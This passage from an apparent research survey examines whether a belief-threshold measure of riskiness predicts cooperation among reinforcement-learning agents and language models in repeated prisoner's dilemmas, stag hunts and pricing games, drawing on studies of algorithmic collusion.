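Human subjects meet a new partner in each match, while the baseline Q-learners keep the same one throughout. To test whether this difference matters, Kasberger and colleagues divided training into matches of random length and gave the agents a separate state for the start of a match. When the same two agents kept meeting, cooperation was similar to that in the baseline.

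Drawing each partner at random from a group of ten had a much larger effect. Cooperation stayed below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48. With R = 48 and δ = 0.9, where the threshold is only 6%, cooperation fell from 66% for fixed pairs to below 10%. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and the agents that did cooperate mostly used grim trigger.

This simulation comes closest in the paper to the situation that the belief threshold describes, because each agent meets a partner drawn from a population, decides how to start, and uses the strategy on which the threshold depends. But behaviour differs more from the prediction than it does for fixed pairs. One plausible reason is that two agents can start cooperating together by chance, whereas an agent that starts to cooperate in a group of ten will mostly meet others that have not. The larger groups also trained for longer, because all ten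 agents had to settle, and Kasberger and colleagues leave open how much of the difference this explains.

### Changing the loss from cooperating alone

These twelve games test only half of the measure, because only one of the two losses in the threshold, v/(u+v), varies. The loss from cooperating alone, v = P−S, is always 13, since P is 25 and S is 12 in every game. The loss from abandoning a cooperative partner, u, varies but does not depend on S. A rule that ignored S and ranked the games by u would therefore have produced the same order.

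Calvano and colleagues varied S. They set R to 1 and P to 0, and ran 1,000 pairs of agents for each combination of payoffs and learning settings. Training ended once neither agent had changed its strategy for 25,000 rounds, which took 150,000 to 200,000 rounds on average. For many combinations, the agents cooperated more than 90% of the time.

Changing S substantially affected cooperation, although S appears in neither the equilibrium condition for grim trigger nor the one for win-stay-lose-shift. This supports the general idea behind riskiness, but the direction of the effect does not. The belief threshold rises steadily as S falls, so cooperation should become steadily rarer. With T = 1.8, cooperation instead fell over part of the range of S and rose over the rest. With a low T, changing S had little effect. Calvano and colleagues called the pattern surprising and had no convincing explanation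 for it.

They also noted that economists had explained the influence of S on people by risk aversion, and that Q-learners are not risk-averse. The belief threshold compares expected payoffs, so it doesn't require risk aversion, but it does require beliefs, which Q-learners also lack. S must therefore affect a Q-learner through its experience. When both agents always defect, the correct value of cooperating is P−S below that of defecting, so a lower S leads the learner to record a lower value for cooperating after each lone attempt. This explains why S matters to a Q-learner, but not why the effect of S should change direction.

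The discount factor had a less puzzling effect. With T = 1.5, grim trigger is an equilibrium for δ above 1/3 and win-stay-lose-shift for δ above 1/2, but cooperation appeared only once δ reached about 2/3. For the values of S that Calvano and colleagues examined, the critical discount factor δ* would be between 0.35 and 0.60. So here too, the Q-learners cooperated only when the game was safer than risk dominance requires.

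*Lab to algorithms*, a later working paper by Boczoń, Vespa and Wilson (2024), used the belief threshold to compare Q-learners with people. According to Kasberger and colleagues, its Q-learners had two internal states and cooperated less when the threshold was higher. The paper also compared ordinary, or asynchronous, Q-learners, which update only the Q-table entry for the action they took, with synchronous ones, which also update the entry for the action they did not take, using the payoff they would have received. The asynchronous agents cooperated more.

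After a round of mutual cooperation with R = 40, the ordinary agent records only that cooperating yielded 40, while the synchronous agent also records that defecting would have yielded 50. This extra information makes the synchronous agent more inclined to defect, although the game and its belief threshold are the same for both. Researchers have even found cooperation among Q-learners with no memory. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium for these agents, so a calculation based on the equilibria of the repeated game can't explain their cooperation.

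### Learners that adjust probabilities

Policy-gradient learners hold a probability of cooperating in each state and shift these probabilities in whatever direction has recently raised their total payoff, whereas Q-learners estimate the value of each action. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained pairs of policy-gradient agents with one round of memory. Each match began as though both players had just cooperated and continued with probability 0.95 after each round. Lerer and Peysakhovich simultaneously increased the temptation to defect and the loss from cooperating alone.

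The agents cooperated reliably only when cooperating was the better choice in a single round, which means the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Matches this long make cooperation look quite safe. If defecting on a cooperator yields one and a half times as much as mutual cooperation, the belief threshold is 11% or less. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that people tend to cooperate in games like these.

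They also explain why one argument for cooperation does not apply to a pair of learners. In a large population of defectors, a few tit-for-tat players can spread because each loses a little against every defector but gains a lot on meeting another tit-for-tat player. An agent that switches to tit-for-tat while learning with a single partner gets this gain only if the partner happens to switch at the same time. The equality between the belief threshold and the basin of defection in replicator dynamics depends on meetings between tit-for-tat players.

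In response, they built cooperation into the agent. They trained one policy to maximise the two players' joint payoff and another to play selfishly. The finished agent follows the cooperative policy while keeping a running total of what its partner has gained by deviating. Once the total passes a limit, the agent switches to the selfish policy until the partner has lost more than it gained, and then returns to cooperating. In the running example at R = 40, a player gains 10 points by defecting and loses 15 in a round of mutual defection, so a single round of punishment would be enough.

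In a video game in which two players collect coins, selfish learners that trained against each other ended up grabbing every coin they could. A selfish learner that trained against the new agent learned to cooperate. Selfish learners can therefore discover cooperation in this game, but they have too little reason to cooperate when they train against each other.

### Language models

A language model reads a description of a game's rules and picks a move. It learns the game by trial and error only if someone trains it to. In a 2023 version of their paper, Kasberger and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. At medium values of δ and R, it cooperated about as much as people do, mostly by always cooperating or by playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift. But changes in δ and R had no significant effect on how much it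 cooperated, so the belief threshold could not even rank the games by the model's level of cooperation. S was 12 throughout, so the experiment did not test whether the model would respond to the loss from cooperating alone. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than the language models of 2026, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence about that loss from a different kind of game, a simulated run on an investment fund. Each of thirty investors either withdraws their money now, for a certain payoff of 1, or stays. Staying pays more when the economy is strong and less when others withdraw, because the fund must sell assets at a loss to pay them.

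When the economy is fairly strong (0.7 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1) and the fund's assets are moderately hard to sell, staying pays 1.40 if everyone stays and 0.92 if the other 29 withdraw. Everyone staying and everyone withdrawing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt, and staying is risk-dominant. Making the assets harder to sell lowers the payoff from staying alone but doesn't change the payoff when everyone stays, just as lowering S does for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

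Q-learners in this game behaved much as risk dominance predicts. After 500,000 rounds of training, they all stayed when staying was risk-dominant and all withdrew when it was not, and they withdrew more often when the assets were harder to sell. The theory fits these results far better than those from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but this game is also much simpler to learn, since an agent has only two actions and does not need to discover how its partner responds to past moves.

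However, the prediction failed after a change to the fund's payouts that should have made no difference. Instead of a return that rose smoothly with the strength of the economy, the fund now paid either its full return or nothing, with the same average. The Q-learners then withdrew in many situations where staying was risk-dominant, and even in some where staying was better whatever the others did. A single Q-learner with no other investors made the same mistake.

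The updating rule suggests a reason. Suppose staying pays 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, for an expected payoff of 1.6, and the learning rate is 0.1, as in the simulations. Five zero payoffs in a row lower a correct estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1. The agent then stays only when it explores, so it has little chance to correct its estimate. A Q-learner can thus avoid a risky action without being risk-averse or doubting its partners. The belief threshold does not capture this effect because it uses only average payoffs.

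Anand and colleagues gave the same decisions to two OpenAI language models, 4o-mini and o3-mini. The models behaved the same way whether the fund paid a smooth return or all-or-nothing. When the assets were fairly easy to sell, the models withdrew almost only when the economy was so weak that withdrawing was best for everyone, so they stayed in some situations where risk dominance favours withdrawing. When the assets were very hard to sell, the models failed to coordinate at intermediate strengths of the economy, though repeated reasoning helped them settle near the risk-dominant cut-off. The models responded to the payoff from staying alone, but their game offered no gain from exploiting a partner who cooperates.

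## Why comparing two strategies misleads for adaptive learners

The belief threshold ranks games in roughly the right order for Q-learners, but it misplaces the boundary between cooperation and defection. The threshold comes from a comparison in which each player chooses between two strategies, knows what each strategy would earn, and chooses independently of the partner. The comparison also assumes that the outcome depends only on the game, not on how the players learn. Learning agents can violate all of these assumptions.

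### Strategies outside the comparison

A Q-learner with one round of memory can end up with any of sixteen strategies. With R = 48 and δ of at least 0.9, Kasberger and colleagues found win-shift-lose-shift most often, though it is never an equilibrium when both players use it. The two players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Suppose one of them defects in a round when both are due to cooperate. It gets T instead of R, and both players defect in the next round, as they would have done anyway. The deviator therefore gains T−R and loses nothing in later rounds, at any discount factor.

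Kasberger and colleagues explain how Q-learners can fall into this strategy all the same. With R = 48 and δ = 0.9, it might happen like this:

1. Both agents defect in every state and get 25 a round. The Q-value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards 25/(1−0.9) = 250. The Q-value of cooperating in that state stays where it is, at 270 say, because neither agent tries it.
2. When the Q-value of defecting drops below 270, an agent starts to cooperate. If its partner is still defecting, it gets 12 and soon goes back to defecting. If the partner switches at about the same time, both get 48, and the Q-value of cooperating rises.
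3. The agents are now in the state that follows mutual cooperation, where their tables still favour defecting. They defect, get 25, and return to the state in which they cooperate.
4. As the cycle repeats, the Q-value of cooperating after mutual defection approaches 371.

Defecting at that point would really be worth 373. To learn this, an agent needs an accurate value for the state that follows, in which it has just exploited its partner. That value is 359, but the agent reaches the state only by exploring at the right moment, and its estimate may date from a time when mutual defection went on indefinitely. If the estimate is 300, defecting appears to be worth only 50 + 0.9 × 300 = 320. An estimate little more than 2 points too low is enough to hide the gain. At R = 40 the estimate would have to be more than 11 points too low, which helps explain why the strategy is much rarer there.

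Win-shift-lose-shift became less common but did not disappear when Kasberger and colleagues made their agents keep exploring during training. Changing the starting table made little difference to the mix of strategies. Agents with two or three rounds of memory learned variants of the same strategy, and cycles became longer with more memory and with higher R and δ. Comparing permanent cooperation with permanent defection leaves out these cycles.

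Adding a third strategy can also reverse which of the original two earns more. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, grim trigger earns 123.5 on average and always defect earns 112.5 against a partner who is equally likely to play either. If the partner might also cooperate unconditionally, and all three strategies are equally likely, always defect earns more on average.

| Player's strategy | Against grim trigger | Against always defect | Against always cooperate | Average |
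|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 160 | 87 | 160 | 135.7 |
| Always defect | 125 | 100 | 200 | 141.7 |
| Always cooperate | 160 | 48 | 160 | 122.7 |

With unconditional cooperation added to the possible strategies, the partner is more likely to start by cooperating, but always defecting is now the best choice because a defector can exploit an unconditional cooperator forever. Adding tit-for-tat instead would have strengthened the case for cooperating.

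If grim trigger and always defect remain equally likely, the ranking reverses once the chance of meeting an unconditional cooperator exceeds about 22%. At δ = 0.95, that chance would have to exceed 40%, but only 13% of the baseline agents in that game always cooperated. The reversal is therefore a danger mainly in games where cooperation is only moderately safe.

Including all sixteen strategies does not solve the problem. Their payoffs are easy to calculate, but the comparison also needs a probability for each strategy. Equal probabilities would be arbitrary, and realistic ones come from observing the agents learn, which already shows the outcome the comparison was meant to predict.

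### Values the agents never learn

The two-strategy comparison uses the true long-run payoff of each strategy. A Q-learner acts on its estimates, which can stay wrong for a long time in situations it seldom meets. The values in its starting table can therefore decide the outcome. The theorem of Bertrand and colleagues identifies starting values that lead to cooperation, under these conditions:

- The two agents share a single Q-table, an arrangement known as self-play, and remember one round.
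- They begin in the state that follows mutual defection, with a table that favours defecting in every state.
- δ is above (T−R)/(R−P), so that win-stay-lose-shift is an equilibrium.
- The Q-value of cooperating after mutual defection is between P/(1−δ) and (P+δR)/(1−δ²).
- The Q-value of cooperating after mutual cooperation is between (P+δR)/(1−δ²) and R/(1−δ), and is also higher than the Q-value of defecting after mutual defection.

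If the agents never explore, they are then certain to learn win-stay-lose-shift. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the first of the two ranges runs from 100 to about 126 and the second from about 126 to 160. The table shows a pair of agents with a learning rate of 0.15. Their starting values are 110 for cooperating and 120 for defecting after mutual defection, and 140 for cooperating and 145 for defecting after mutual cooperation.

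| Rounds | Moves | Changes in the Q-table |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | Both defect | Defecting after mutual defection falls from 120 to 109.7, below the 110 for cooperating |
| 20–23 | Both cooperate, then both defect, twice | Defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 145 to 136.3, below the 140 for cooperating |
| 24 onwards | Both cooperate | Cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 140 towards 160 |

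In rounds 20 to 23, the agents use win-shift-lose-shift. The boundary between the two ranges, (P+δR)/(1−δ²), is what defecting after mutual cooperation is worth in that cycle. The agents leave the cycle because their initial value for continuing to cooperate is higher than this.

T and S don't enter the calculation, because two agents that share a table and don't explore always make the same move, so neither ever exploits the other. If S were −1,000, the critical discount factor would rise to 0.99, but these agents would start cooperating in the same round. By the same arithmetic, they cooperate permanently at R = 32 from suitable starting values, although win-stay-lose-shift is not an equilibrium there. Bertrand and colleagues exclude such games. An agent that explored enough would discover that defecting gives a higher payoff.

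The guarantee is weaker for agents that explore. If the exploration and learning rates are low enough, the agents reach either win-stay-lose-shift or win-shift-lose-shift with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Agents that both use win-shift-lose-shift cooperate only half the time, so the theorem doesn't guarantee full cooperation. In simulations with a belief threshold of about 8%, low exploration and learning rates usually led to cooperation, but no cooperation emerged when agents went against their preferred move 20% of the time.

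Bertrand and colleagues also tried a neural network. A programmer cannot set its starting values directly, so they first trained it for 500 steps against a partner that moved at random, which teaches an agent to defect. It then played against itself with gradually less exploration and had learned win-stay-lose-shift after about 6,000 steps.

The proof depends on the shared table, as Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge. Agents with separate tables may switch to cooperation at different times, and the one that switches first gets S. They cite simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which such agents still cooperated most of the time, but a proof for that case would be much harder.

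More exploration partly fixes this problem by giving agents better estimates of their payoffs. But it also changes those payoffs, because a partner that explores behaves differently from one that doesn't. The alternative is to compare the strategies using the agents' own estimates instead of the true payoffs, which requires access to the tables that store those estimates.

### Mistakes that the two agents share

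The belief threshold assumes that the partner is cooperative with the same probability p whether the player cooperates or defects. Two agents that learn together can violate this assumption even if they explore independently, because what each records depends on both moves. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call the resulting link between the agents' estimates spontaneous coupling.

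The problem is easiest to see in agents with no memory, whose tables have only two entries. Suppose two such agents, A and B, play the game with R = 48, have a learning rate of 0.15 and care only about the current round. Both prefer to cooperate at the start, but A explores by defecting in round 1.

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's values (cooperate, defect) | B's values (cooperate, defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
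| Start | | | 47.0, 45.0 | 47.0, 45.0 |
| 1 | Defect | Cooperate | 47.0, 45.8 | 41.8, 45.0 |
| 2 | Cooperate | Defect | 41.8, 45.8 | 41.8, 45.8 |
| 3 | Defect | Defect | 41.8, 42.6 | 41.8, 42.6 |
| 4 | Defect | Defect | 41.8, 40.0 | 41.8, 40.0 |
| 5 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 42.7, 40.0 | 42.7, 40.0 |

After two rounds the agents' tables are identical, although only one agent explored. Mutual defection then quickly lowers the value they assign to defecting, while the value they assign to cooperating stays at 41.8. Cooperating with a defector is actually worth 12, but the agents don't learn this because they stop and resume cooperating at the same time. In effect, they compare the payoff for mutual cooperation, R, with the payoff for mutual defection, P. The belief threshold also depends on the temptation, T−R, and the loss, P−S.

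Banchio and Mantegazza analysed such agents by replacing their random updates with average ones, which gives a system of differential equations. In the games they studied, the temptation and the loss from cooperating alone are equal, and both shrink as mutual cooperation becomes more valuable. They proved that agents that start with identical tables always end up defecting if their exploration rate is above a critical value. Below that value, some starting values lead to defection, while others lead to a mixture in which the agents cooperate at least half the time.

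In the game with T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8, the critical exploration rate is two thirds, while researchers typically use a rate of 10% or less. Agents that start with different tables behave chaotically, but in simulations they cooperated about as often as the formula for identical agents predicts.

Since mutual defection is the only equilibrium for agents without memory, the belief threshold has no cooperative equilibrium to compare with always defecting.

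Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, used stochastic stability to determine how memoryless Q-learners behave in the very long run as exploration becomes rare. Learners that explore with a fixed probability, regardless of their estimates, defect almost all the time, but learners that use softmax choice, which makes them less likely to try an action the lower its estimated value, may cooperate almost all the time.

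Suppose R = 40 and P = 25, but S rises from 12 to 20 and the learning rate is 0.15. These agents also care only about the current round.

- **Leaving mutual defection.** Cooperating has a value of 20, which is 5 points below defecting. If both agents try it in the same round, its value rises to 23. If they both try it again, it rises to about 25.6, and they now prefer it. A lone attempt in between would lower the value again, so the joint attempts have to follow one another and their difficulty adds up. Adding the gaps for both agents gives 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14.
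- **Leaving mutual cooperation.** Cooperating has a value of 40 and defecting a value of 25, so the first agent to try defecting has to overcome a gap of 15. Each attempt raises the value of defecting, and it stays raised while the agents go back to cooperating. Later attempts are therefore easier, and only the first, hardest step counts.

Since 14 is less than 15, defection is easier to leave, and the agents spend almost all their time cooperating. With a learning rate of 0.1, they would need three joint attempts to leave defection, for a total of 18.4, and would almost always defect. With S at its usual value of 12, no learning rate produces cooperation for any R below 50.

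T does not appear in this calculation because whether an agent tries defecting depends on its current estimate, not on the payoff it would actually get from defecting. If T rose from 50 to 500 in the example, the critical discount factor would rise from 0.50 to 0.97, but the agents would still cooperate.

Dolgopolov's result for agents with a fixed exploration probability appears to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose agents explore in the same way and do cooperate. But Banchio and Mantegazza fix the exploration rate and make every update very small, while Dolgopolov fixes the update size and studies long-run behavior as exploration becomes ever rarer. When exploration is that rare, the agents leave mutual defection only if both explore in the same round, which is much less likely than the single explorations that undermine cooperation. A coupled pair may therefore cooperate for a long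 time before bad luck drives it into defection.

One way to repair coupling is to change the learner rather than the measure. Suppose A and B update synchronously, so that each also records what the move it didn't make would have earned. In every round, each then records a higher payoff for defecting than for cooperating, by 2 points if its partner cooperated and 13 if its partner defected. Within five rounds both agents prefer to defect, and they never change back. Banchio and Mantegazza proved more generally that an agent that learns equally fast about all its actions will learn to play a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the others do, even if its opponents use different algorithms.

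*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) measured how prices in a simulated market depend on which values the sellers' algorithms update. Two sellers offered the same product, which cost each of them 2 to supply, and customers would pay up to 10 for it. The algorithms had no memory and ignored future profits, so the only equilibrium prices were 2.03 and 2.13. When the algorithms updated only the value of the price they had charged, the median price across 100 runs was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. When they also worked out what every other price would have earned, all 100 runs ended at 2.13.

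Even an algorithm that used only the fact that a higher price cannot increase sales brought prices down far more than random exploration did. With five sellers instead of two, the ordinary algorithms also showed little tendency to settle above competitive prices.

Updating unchosen actions worked less well when the algorithms remembered the last prices and valued future profits. Prices were well below those of ordinary algorithms but still above the competitive level. Asker and colleagues attribute part of this excess to the threat of lower profits after a price cut, the same kind of incentive that sustains grim trigger. Updating unchosen actions therefore removes much of the accidental cooperation but leaves some of the kind that the riskiness measure describes.

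### Selection by the learning rule

*Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) shows that even what the agents observe can change which equilibrium they learn, so the payoffs and discount factor alone don't determine the outcome.

Possnig's agents are firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. They use actor-critic learning, in which an algorithm keeps a policy and an estimate of how well it performs, and uses the estimate to improve the policy. In the long run, such agents can learn an equilibrium only if it is locally stable, meaning that the learning process returns to it after a small disturbance.

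Repeating the single-round equilibrium for ever is the counterpart of always defecting. This is an equilibrium whatever the firms observe, but they can't always learn it. Firms that react only to the last price can learn it if a firm's best output does not respond too strongly to its rival's. If they react to a richer signal, whose value can change sharply after a deviation, the equilibrium may be unstable even when that condition holds. The firms may then learn to keep output low and to punish deviations with periods of high output. In one simulation, firms that started near the single-round equilibrium moved away from it towards the collusive one.

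Possnig knows of no other selection criterion for repeated games that rules out the single-round equilibrium when that equilibrium is unique. Risk dominance can favour cooperation over always defecting, but it doesn't rule out agents learning to always defect.

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) also studies local stability, but its result excludes almost nothing. It shows that agents using Q-learning, or a family of methods that includes policy-gradient learning, can learn any strict subgame-perfect equilibrium if they start close enough to it and make small enough updates. An equilibrium is strict if every deviation makes the deviating player worse off.

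Their result is a folk theorem for learning agents. With δ close to 1 and enough memory, two agents can settle near practically any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each of them more than P. At R = 40, these pairs include 40 points each, as well as 45 for one agent and 26 for the other, which they would get by alternating between mutual cooperation and rounds in which the first exploits the second.

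Always defect is a strict equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma because a player who cooperates alone loses P−S, so under these methods always defect always has its own learning basin. This does not conflict with Possnig's result, because the theorem covers games with finitely many actions, while Possnig's firms choose output on a continuous scale.

At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift are also strict equilibria, so the theorem gives all three strategies a basin but does not determine which one the agents will reach. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues suggest that the relative sizes of the basins could provide a selection rule, but leave calculating those sizes to future work.

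They also write that standard learning algorithms are prone to find these basins. Their theorem assumes the agents start nearby, so it doesn't show this. Kasberger and colleagues' baseline agents cooperated only 0.35% of the time in this game, which suggests that at least some cooperative basins are hard to find from an ordinary start.

Fully fixing the two-strategy comparison would require replacing its range of beliefs with the learning basin of the algorithm being studied. Schaefer's energy ratio is a step in that direction, but Schaefer estimated part of the critical value from simulations of the same agents whose behaviour it is meant to predict.

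### The case for keeping the measure

When R or δ rises, the belief threshold falls and Q-learners generally cooperate more. Kasberger and colleagues estimated the effects on cooperation from 900,000 simulations covering twelve games and 75 combinations of memory, learning rate and exploration. On average, raising δ by 0.1 increased cooperation by almost 10 percentage points, and raising R by 1 increased it by about 2. Going from the lowest to the highest value therefore adds about 43 percentage points for δ and 31 for R.

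The agents' own settings mattered less on average. Raising the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.25 reduced cooperation by less than 2 points, and a longer memory increased it by about 1 point or less. Varying exploration across its full range changed it by between 5 and 15 points. These averages combine opposite effects in safer and riskier games. Still, knowing the game would help more than knowing the agents' settings in predicting how much two unfamiliar Q-learners will cooperate.

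The measure is also easy to use because it needs only the four payoffs and δ. A competition authority might be able to estimate these for a market, but it would rarely know how the sellers' algorithms explore or what values they started with. Kasberger and colleagues conclude that the conditions that favour collusion are broadly the same for algorithms as for people.

This success is weaker evidence for riskiness than it seems, because a higher R favours cooperation under almost any theory, and so does a higher δ under any theory in which the future matters. All the conditions below become easier to meet as R rises, but they depend on different payoffs.

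| Condition | Payoffs that matter | Other things that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger is an equilibrium | T, R, P | δ |
| Grim trigger risk-dominates always defect | T, R, P, S | δ |
| Agents that share a table and do not explore reach cooperation | R, P | δ, starting values |
| Memoryless agents with softmax exploration cooperate in the long run | R, P, S | Learning rate |

An experiment has to vary T or S to tell these explanations apart, but Kasberger and colleagues kept both constant. Calvano and colleagues varied S in *Q-Learning to Cooperate*, their 2018 study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the temptation to defect was strong, the effect of S on cooperation reversed partway through the range of S, which none of the four conditions predicts.

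## Cooperating with a partner that is still learning

A partner sees an agent's moves but not the reasons for them, so it cannot tell a defection made while exploring from the start of a betrayal.

### How one random move ends cooperation

If two grim-trigger agents each play the opposite of their intended move 1% of the time, they cooperate for about 50 rounds on average before one slips. Both then defect until both slip in the same round, which happens about once in 10,000 rounds.

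Two agents that use win-stay-lose-shift recover after a single round of mutual defection. The table shows long-run results at R = 40.

| | Mutual cooperation with a copy of itself | Average payoff with a copy of itself | Average payoff against always defect, without slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.5% of rounds | 25.2 | 25 |
| Tit-for-tat | 25% of rounds | 31.8 | 25 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 96% of rounds | 39.5 | 18.5 |

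Grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection, so it loses little to a defector and has a much lower belief threshold than win-stay-lose-shift. This also makes it the worst of the three strategies with a partner that explores.

The damage depends on how long the game lasts. People in experiments usually start a new match after a few rounds, so two players using grim trigger would rarely defect by mistake before the match ends, but a Q-learner's game may never restart.

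Grim trigger also makes it impossible to tell from a partner's later moves whether it defected by mistake or always defects, because the partner keeps defecting either way. A win-stay-lose-shift partner that defects by mistake soon tries to cooperate again.

### Which strategies survive constant exploration

An agent that keeps exploring also changes what its partner should learn. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out which strategies two Q-learners with one round of memory can sustain in the donation game. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator loses c and the partner gains b. With b = 5 and c = 1, the payoffs are T = 5, R = 4, P = 0 and S = −1.

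A pair of strategies is called stable if, in each of the four states, each agent's prescribed move has a strictly higher long-run value than the alternative, given that both agents explore. If the pair is stable, Q-tables that start close enough to the correct values converge to them. The same test works for actor-critic learners when exploration is rare.

Always defect passes at every exploration rate and discount factor. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation never pass. For the other two strategies, the conditions are

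grim trigger: 2c/[b(1−ε)(2−ε)] < δ < 2c/[(1−ε)(bε+2c)]

win-stay-lose-shift: δ > c/[(1−ε)(b(1−ε)−c)],

where ε is the probability of a random move. Half of these random moves match the intended one, so the 1% slips above correspond to ε = 0.02. With b = 5 and c = 1, the conditions give these ranges:

| Exploration rate ε | Grim trigger is stable if δ is | Win-stay-lose-shift is stable if δ is |
|---|---|---|
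| Near 0 | above 0.20 | above 0.25 |
| 0.01 | between 0.20 and 0.985 | above 0.26 |
| 0.1 | between 0.23 and 0.89 | above 0.32 |
| 0.3 | between 0.34 and 0.82 | above 0.57 |
| 0.5 | between 0.53 and 0.89 | never |

The critical discount factor δ* for this game is 0.33 in every row, because it does not depend on exploration.

Patience can destabilise grim trigger. Suppose ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.99, and both agents are stuck in mutual defection. An agent that cooperates now loses 1 point, but there is a 0.5% chance that its partner randomly cooperates in the same round, which would restore mutual cooperation. That would be worth about 264 points from the next round on, so the attempt gains about 1.3 points on average, more than the 1 point it loses. The agent therefore learns to keep offering cooperation and stops playing grim trigger.

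The loss from cooperating alone makes grim trigger harder to undermine here. In the running example at R = 40, each attempt loses about 13 points, and the same reasoning undermines grim trigger only if δ is above 0.999. A low S therefore makes cooperation riskier to start but the punishment more durable.

A stable strategy can still produce little cooperation. At ε = 0.1, two agents playing grim trigger cooperate with each other in only 2.5% of rounds, compared with 82% for win-stay-lose-shift. At ε = 0.5, grim trigger can still be stable, but the agents cooperate in only about one round in eight.

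Geng and colleagues also simulated agents whose initial tables favoured defection in every state. With δ = 0.999 and exploration falling to 0.01, the agents moved from always defect to win-stay-lose-shift, the only cooperative strategy that the paper's conditions allow at those values. But always defect is stable too, so the conditions do not explain how the agents left it.

### When randomness helps

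The escape comes from another source of randomness, the fluctuations in a learner's value estimates. These estimates fluctuate even if the partner's strategy stays the same, because the learner bases them on a limited number of experiences. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, separated the effect of these fluctuations from the effect of exploration.

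The agents use Expected SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that accounts for the agent's own future exploration. In one version, they update their tables using exact averages instead of samples, so only the starting tables are random. With δ = 0.99 and learning and exploration rates below 0.1, at most 40% to 50% of the starting tables led to win-stay-lose-shift. When the agents completely replaced their old estimates at each update, that share never exceeded 1.6%.

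In a second version, the agents kept their strategies fixed for a few thousand rounds, then updated them using the average of what they had experienced, which still contained sampling error. More than 80% of pairs now reached win-stay-lose-shift, and almost all did with some settings. The shares of pairs playing grim trigger and always defect rose at first and then fell, which suggests that sampling error moves agents away from these strategies more easily than from win-stay-lose-shift.

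Geng and colleagues derived such a difference mathematically for a simpler case, two agents that share a Q-table and play a one-round stag hunt. If the agents average B rounds before each update and have learning rate α, the rates at which they leave each outcome fall exponentially with

leaving mutual cooperation: (B/α) × (R−T)²/(T−P)²

leaving mutual defection: (B/α) × (P−S)²/(R−S)².

T is what a player gets for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag. In the textbook stag hunt (R = 9, T = 8, P = 7, S = 0), the two fractions are 1 and 0.60. The agents therefore switch away from hare more easily and spend most of their time hunting stag, even though hare is risk-dominant.

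This happens because agents have the least data on the action they rarely use. When both hunt hare, an occasional attempt at stag yields 0 or 9, so a few lucky attempts can make stag look better than it is. When both hunt stag, an occasional attempt at hare yields 7 or 8, so agents can't misjudge hare by much. Other payoffs can reverse the result. With T = 8.5 and P = 6, the fractions are 0.04 and 0.44, and the same fluctuations favour hare.

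Sampling noise helps when it moves agents out of defection more easily than out of cooperation. Exploration does more direct harm by disrupting cooperation that agents have already achieved, but it also gives them the experience they need to find cooperation in the first place. In simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn, an exploration rate of 0.3 led to little cooperation, while a rate of 0.03 led to slower learning than intermediate rates did.

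Their games were also exceptionally safe. With δ = 0.99, the belief threshold for grim trigger is at most 0.3%, compared with 2.9% in the safest game that Kasberger and colleagues studied. More exploration raised cooperation only in the three safest games of that study, so the benefits of noise may not extend to games in which cooperation is moderately risky.

### A rule for ignoring a partner's noise

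If cooperation collapses because agents overreact to each other's exploration, reacting less might help. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that makes policy-gradient learners react less in a stag hunt. The agents choose each move without memory of earlier rounds. Two players who both hunt stag get 5 each, a player who hunts stag alone gets −5, and a player who hunts hare always gets 2.

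Hunting stag is better if the partner does so with probability at least

p* = (2+5)/(5+5) = 0.70.

Noise should end cooperation only when a partner that intends to hunt stag fails to do so on more than 30% of its moves, because hare then becomes the better choice. Ordinary exploration rates are far too low to end cooperation on their own.

Ganguly and colleagues argue that cooperation is nevertheless unstable near the threshold and that its collapse is irreversible. Their formula for the decline does not show this, because its value approaches 70% from above without crossing it. They also apply the threshold to the agent's own probability of hunting stag, but the better choice depends on the partner's probability. An agent that rarely hunts stag will still learn to do so if its partner hunts stag 90% of the time.

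Their warning against risk aversion is better supported. An agent that values each action at its average payoff minus half a standard deviation needs to be 87% sure that its partner will hunt stag before it does the same, instead of 70%. The penalty affects only stag, since hare has a certain payoff, so making an agent cautious about its rewards makes it less cooperative.

Their alternative is to make the agent cautious about its updates:

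1. The agent keeps a running estimate, p̂, of how often the partner hunts stag.
2. It measures the partner's unpredictability as p̂(1−p̂), which is highest when the partner hunts stag half the time.
3. After hunting stag, it multiplies its usual update by a "trust factor" of 1/[1 + βp̂(1−p̂)]. After hunting hare, it updates as usual.

With β = 1 and p̂ = 0.7, the trust factor is 0.83, so the agent learns 17% less from each stag hunt. In the full version, β rises when payoffs fall. The "price of paranoia" is the players' total payoff divided by the total they would get if the agent always hunted hare. It equals 1 when the agent has given up on cooperation, so despite its name, a higher value is better.

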